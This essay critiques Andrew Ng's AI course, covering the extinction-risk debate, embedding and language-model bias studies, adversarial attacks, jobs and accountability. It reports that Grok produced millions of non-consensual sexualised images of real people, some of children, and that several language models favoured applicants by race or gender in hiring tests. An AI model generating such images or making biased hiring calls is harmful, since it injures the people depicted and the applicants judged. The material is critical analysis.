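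Ng's most famous argument is that it is too early to worry about evil superintelligence. While at Baidu he wrote, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, that doing so was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". Russell answers that a solution may take a long time too. He argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it. He also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are investing heavily in more capable AI. He suggests comparing this instead to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

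Russell's argument does not depend on AGI being near, so he and Ng could have agreed on when it would arrive and still disagreed about what to do. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, Russell estimated in *Human Compatible* that AGI was about eighty years away, which he considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate.

The asteroid comparison does oversimplify the problem. Astronomers can calculate an orbit, but in 2019 nobody knew what kind of AI to prepare for, and early safety work might have guarded against the wrong kind. That was a reasonable argument for waiting, but it is much weaker now that researchers have capable models to experiment on.

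### Whether fear of AGI crowds out present harms

Ng was already complaining that people neglect real problems because of imaginary ones when he made his Mars comparison. In the same piece, he wrote that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources. He told the Senate forum that the White House and Congress had limited time for AI, that talk of extinction might distract them from products that were actually risky, and that such talk was putting some students off the field. Some critics of the AI industry agree that it is a distraction. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

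Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

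| Study | Participants | Effect of the extinction items on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Rated AI as *more* capable of causing them, by 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Rated their impact 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No significant change in capability, likelihood or impact after the same correction |

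The extinction items raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants in every group of the last study still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. The drop in the second study is the only real hint of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The experiments do not rule out a slower effect, since five headlines are far less than weeks of coverage. Participants also came from Prolific, where people take surveys for pay. Hoes is suitably modest in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

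Ng's complaint, however, is mostly about lawmakers and budgets, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. People can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, but a committee that works on one bill has less time for others, and a funder cannot spend the same grant twice. But alarm about extinction may also attract money that would never have gone to research on bias. Testing Ng's complaint would require tracking hearings, bills and grants for several years to see whether work on present harms shrank when interest in extinction grew.

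Two recent laws and policies suggest, but don't prove, that governments can attend to loss of control over AI as well as its other risks. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act lists disinformation, cyberattacks and accidents alongside loss of control. Listing these risks together is easy, though, and regulators will still have to divide their time between them.

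Ng himself gives the American example in a 2026 letter in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. He discusses a White House executive order issued after Mythos proved very good at finding flaws in software. He calls the security danger "a legitimate risk" and the order a reasonable compromise, partly because it strengthens defences and lets AI companies share models with the government voluntarily. In this case, concern about the most advanced models led to action on a danger Ng considers real. He also warns that lobbyists will use that danger to push for excessive rules, as he says they already did with fears of extinction.

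### "Science fiction" and self-interest

In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". According to Constantin, Ng said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the AI boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. He was responding to a wave of alarm that began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views, and that some researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher.

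Ng has made the accusation for years. In his Senate statement he said large companies wanted licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, especially for open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. He accepted that some people who promote these fears are sincere, but also listed charities that raise funds to fight "phantoms" and individuals who earn speaking fees. In a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respects sincere worry about extinction, but criticised organisations that survey the public to find the most effective messages against AI.

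Large AI companies do have an incentive to stress the dangers of AI. Rules with fixed compliance costs hurt start-ups more than large companies, and calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But the events of 2026 fit the theory poorly. Coxon gave up his job, and Constantin's publication, The Next Web, looked at the resignation posts that followed his and found imitation rather than coordination. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). A slower pace could protect companies that are already ahead, but it would also delay the products they hope to sell.

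People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Ng's businesses depend on people wanting to learn and use AI. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, and would lose a great deal if governments slowed AI development. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang puts the chance of AI doomsday at 0% and suspects that people who warn of it have hidden motives. His 0% estimate is a stronger claim than Ng's, since Ng concedes that he cannot prove extinction impossible.

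The argument over motives had gone much the same way in 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Elon Musk, who had just founded an AI company, answered Ng by saying the risk came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also objected. His motives are harder for Ng to question, because he had left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers.

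Lobbying records would test Ng's charge better than anyone's biography, because they could show whether the companies that warn of extinction ask for rules that only large firms can afford. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly asked for lighter rules at first. He wants governments to require transparency, then use what they learn to write stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises this approach as far too slow for someone who expects powerful AI within a year or two. Ng also asked the Senate for mandatory transparency, but he wanted it to apply to products with many users, so a small company with a powerful model and few customers would be largely exempt.

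## The lesson on ethics, jobs and society

Ng complains that fear of AGI distracts people from "the real issues", which the rest of Week 4 covers. In the 2019 version of the Coursera videos, he discusses explainability in "A realistic view of AI", then spends nine minutes on bias, seven on attacks that fool AI systems, four on harmful uses, and seven each on developing economies and jobs. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found it "quite refreshing" that he gave a quarter of the course to society and ethics, which most AI courses left out. The share is 19% by video time, though a course that teaches managers how to profit from AI could easily have left these subjects out too.

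### The homemaker analogy

Ng's main example of bias comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that a computer uses to represent words. The computer works out the numbers from how people use each word in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers for each word, but Ng uses two so that he can plot them on a chart. He puts "man" at (1,1), "computer programmer" at (3,2) and "woman" at (2,3).

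He then asks the system to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" "Computer programmer" is two steps right and one step up from "man". The same steps from "woman" lead to (4,4), the position of "homemaker". Ng says a less biased system would answer "computer programmer".

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found this answer in an embedding built from Google News articles. They also had a computer generate 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. For 29 of the pairs, including nurse and surgeon, at least half the workers saw a gender stereotype. Many of the others, such as queen and king, were harmless. A search engine that used such an embedding might rank John's web page above Mary's when someone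 looked for a computer science student, even if the pages differed only in the names.

Ng says that a few of an embedding's numbers carry the bias and that setting them to zero reduces it a lot, though he admits he is simplifying. Gender is a direction that mixes many of the embedding's numbers, so it doesn't have numbers of its own. In Ng's chart, "woman" is one step right and two steps up from "man", and "homemaker" is the same distance and direction from "computer programmer". Removing that direction from both jobs puts them at the same point, (1.6, −0.8), because they differed only in gender.

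Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated the gender direction from ten pairs of words, such as "mother" and "father", and removed it from words that ought to be neutral. The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests. They argued that computers should at least not make society's biases worse, in reply to the objection that embeddings only reflect society and that people should fix society instead.

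The famous answer is largely due to a rule in the software, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) showed in *Fair is Better than Sensational*. The standard program for solving analogies cannot return a word that appears in the question, so it could not answer "computer programmer". When Nissim and colleagues removed this rule, the same embedding gave "computer programmer", the answer Ng wanted. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the rule in an appendix, but Ng leaves it out.

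That doesn't make the embedding fair. Without the rule, the program also answers that man is to king as woman is to king, and its score on a standard set of analogies drops from 74% to 21%, mostly because it repeats a word from the question. So the analogy is poor evidence either way. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, and there are better ways to show this without the analogy program. For example, the occupations closest to "she" in the Google News embedding were homemaker, nurse and receptionist.

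A more serious problem with the repair is that zeroing removes the bias that is easiest to measure but leaves much of the rest. For *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender and had a computer sort them into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender leanings 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% of the time afterwards. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to favour men from words that don't refer to gender.

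Besides zeroing, Ng recommends more inclusive data, regular audits and a diverse workforce, and these suit his other examples better. He mentions a company that scrapped a hiring tool because it discriminated against women, face recognition that worked less well on dark skin, and loan software that quoted some minorities higher interest rates. An audit that compared error rates between groups would reveal the problem with face recognition without anyone having to examine how the system works.

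### Bias in language models

In the sequel, Ng says that many large language models, after only their initial training, would fill the gap in a sentence about a chief executive with the word "man". Developers therefore ask people to score a model's answers, giving low scores to prejudiced or nonsensical ones. They train a second model to predict those scores, then use it to train the first model to give answers that people prefer. Ng says this makes models much less likely to show bias.

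Bias may be visible only across many answers. A rater who sees a single sentence has little reason to mark down "man" for a chief executive, since many chief executives are men, even if the model gives that answer nearly every time.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested eight models trained on human feedback. Among them, GPT-4 did well on the usual tests of bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers also gave the models lists of words such as "wedding" and "office" and told them to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. With tests of this kind, they found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an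 executive's.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models. They compared quick answers with answers a model gave after "reasoning", or working through the problem in writing. A score of 1 means the answers were completely stereotyped, and 0 means they were unbiased.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
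|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

These averages probably overstate the problem, because Apsel and Jones used only the fifteen stereotypes that had previously shown consistent bias. The OpenAI row also compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, models trained with human feedback kept many of their stereotypes, and reasoning removed most of the bias in only some of them.

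In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested interview decisions more directly than a word-sorting task does. They gave 14 models about 6,000 real American job adverts and 24,024 pairs of invented applicants. The applicants in each pair were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. They asked the models whether to call each applicant.

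GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in an earlier experiment on large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results were weak. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

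In the 2019 course, Ng hopes that AI will start with about as much bias as people, because it learned from them, and that engineers will then reduce it. GPT-3.5-turbo fits the first part of that hope well, even though Bai and colleagues list it among the models trained on human feedback. But several later models were biased in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias caused this, which is plausible, but they did not test the cause and had only one model from 2023.

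The direction of the bias may also depend on the job. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), several studies found that models prefer women, but another found that ChatGPT reproduced the masculine slant of job adverts in male-dominated fields when it judged candidates. Ng is right that training can change how biased a model is, but employers can't assume that a newer model is fair. They would need to test it on their own vacancies, which makes auditing the most useful of Ng's remedies.

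### Attacks and harmful uses

Some AI systems fail because someone is trying to fool them. Ng calls this an adversarial attack. He shows a picture of a hummingbird that a system identifies correctly but labels a hammer after a change to the pixels that most people wouldn't notice. Attackers can also alter real objects. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed glasses that made a system mistake a man for the actress Milla Jovovich, and another group put stickers on a stop sign so that a system no longer recognised it.

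Defences exist, but they can slow a system down, and in 2019 Ng thought they were not yet good enough for every important use. He sensibly suggests considering whether anyone has a reason to attack. Few people would bother to sneak a scratched coffee mug past a factory's inspection system, but fraudsters have a reason to attack the systems that detect fraud. Ng, who once led anti-fraud teams, recalls that they sometimes had only hours to respond to a new attack.

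He also discusses people who use AI to do harm through deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), oppressive surveillance, and fake comments about products or politics. He is optimistic about fighting all of these because of what happened with spam. Far more people want spam filters to work than want spam to get through, so the defenders have more resources. He expects that "the side of good will prevail", though only after years of work.

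A scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a hard case for this argument. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. X, the social network where Grok posted the images, restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in pictures.

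Email providers have good reason to fight spam, because it annoys their customers. With Grok, the same business owned both the image generator and the social network, X. It had plenty of resources and could have restricted the feature sooner. People outside the company had much less power. Marsh, who leads technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into the problem. Several governments opened investigations, so the defenders may still win. But Ng's argument is about who wins in the end, and it doesn't address the millions of images made before then.

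Fraud figures don't much support his optimism either. Reported losses from internet crime in the United States rose 26% in 2025 to $20.9 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Some of that increase may reflect more reporting, because complaints also rose, from about 860,000 to just over a million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI counted AI-assisted crime separately for the first time and put the losses at $893 million, about 4% of the total. It thinks the true figure could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. One year of data can't show whether defenders are gaining on criminals who use AI.

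### Developing economies

Ng describes economic development as a ladder. Countries have typically started with farm exports, moved on to clothing and simple parts, and later made electronics and cars. AI could automate work on the lower rungs, which would leave poorer countries with no way to start climbing. He hopes AI can also be a "trampoline" that lets them jump to a higher rung.

His evidence is that some countries have skipped stages before. India and China built relatively few landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and some developing economies have taken up mobile payments faster than countries where credit cards were already common. He advises governments to invest in education, work with companies, and apply AI to industries where their country is already strong. A country that is good at producing coffee, for example, should develop AI for coffee instead of trying to build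 its own search engine.

The advice is practical, but the comparison with phones is incomplete. A country that skips landlines still gets telephone service, while one that skips clothing factories misses out on the wages and skills that factory work gave to large numbers of people with little schooling. AI for coffee might raise a country's exports while reducing the number of people employed to grow the crop. Ng sees the problem with the ladder clearly, but he doesn't explain what those people would do instead.

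### Jobs

Ng calls AI "automation on steroids". He cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that automation will displace 400 to 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. He adds that, according to the same report, AI may create even more jobs, including some that don't have names yet. For the United States, he quotes estimates of 16 million jobs displaced by 2030, from PwC, and 80 million by 2035, from the Bank of England. The dates differ by five years, but a fivefold difference for one country suggests that neither estimate is very reliable.

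He explains that researchers typically produce such estimates by dividing a job into tasks, judging how easily AI could do each one, and treating the job as at risk if most of its tasks are easy to automate. Using this method, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, found that routine and repetitive jobs were most at risk and that jobs with more variety or social contact were safer.

Thinking about tasks is better than asking whether AI can do a whole job, but the results depend on what researchers believe AI can do at the time. In 2019 they did not believe it could write a sympathetic email. AI agents can now do long programming tasks, and programming is neither routine nor badly paid, so the old ranking is a poor guide to who is exposed to automation today. The method also measures only what employers could automate. Whether they do depends on cost, law and customers, and demand for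 work can rise when it becomes cheaper.

These problems make McKinsey's estimate hard to check against employment figures, even with 2030 only four years away. Its lower figure for displaced jobs is more than twice the number of people unemployed worldwide in 2024, so the effect would be obvious if most of those workers stayed out of work. But workers who find new jobs no longer count as unemployed, so low unemployment in 2026 would not refute the estimate, and a rise could have other causes. A better test would follow workers in jobs with many automatable tasks and compare them with similar workers in jobs with few.

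Ng's favourite example is radiology. A trainee radiologist once asked him whether to give up medicine and learn AI. Ng said no, and suggested combining the two, because few people understand both. In the sequel, he recalls Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. More than five years later, none of Ng's radiologist friends had lost their job to AI. He points out that reading images is only one of about 30 tasks radiologists do, which also include explaining results and dealing with patients who panic during a scan.

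Hinton's forecast was clearly wrong about timing, and Ng's explanation is convincing. But a count of tasks doesn't show how much of the working day each one takes. If reading images takes up half of it, a hospital with AI that reads them well could need fewer radiologists, unless doctors order more scans. Radiologists have years of expertise to combine with AI. The advice to combine the two is less useful to a call-centre worker, whose main task may be the one that AI takes over.

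Ng proposes a "conditional basic income" for people who lose their jobs. The government would support them and give those who are able to learn an incentive to keep studying. He prefers this to a universal basic income partly because he worries that unconditional money could weaken people's desire to do meaningful work, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The scheme would help most if people were unemployed because they lacked skills that employers wanted, and much less if there were too few jobs. It would also create a large market for online courses, which Ng's companies sell.

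### Accountability, consent and power

Ng mostly presents ethical problems as faults that AI teams can fix. That is useful for the people who build these systems, and he goes beyond engineering when he recommends audits and a diverse workforce. But he says little about the people these systems affect. For example, he doesn't explain who should be held responsible if a hiring system unfairly rejects someone, or how that person could appeal.

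According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The case matters to the managers who take Ng's course because many of them buy such software instead of building it, and they need to know what they are still responsible for when a supplier's system makes a mistake. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

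Consent gets even less attention. In Week 1 Ng tells companies they can collect data by watching what users do on a website, including which prices they accept. He reminds them to consider copyright when they download data, but he doesn't suggest asking users for permission. He also leaves consent out of his discussion of deepfakes. He worries that viewers will believe a fake video, and notes that BuzzFeed was open about having faked one of Barack Obama. The people in Grok's images had not agreed to appear undressed. Most of the harm did not depend on anyone believing the images were real, so software that detects fakes would not have helped.

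Ng does discuss power when he warns that oppressive governments may use AI to watch their citizens, but he is less wary of companies. Auditing works only if a company allows it and someone can act on the results. X's treatment of AlgorithmWatch shows how easily a company can refuse.

Ng says that AI ethics is complex and deserves its own course of four weeks or longer, and nobody could cover it properly in the time he gives it. But he spends seven minutes on attacks that use stickers and trick glasses to fool AI systems, though he says many companies will never need to worry about such attacks. He could have used that time to discuss accountability, because every manager who buys an AI system has to decide who will answer for its mistakes.
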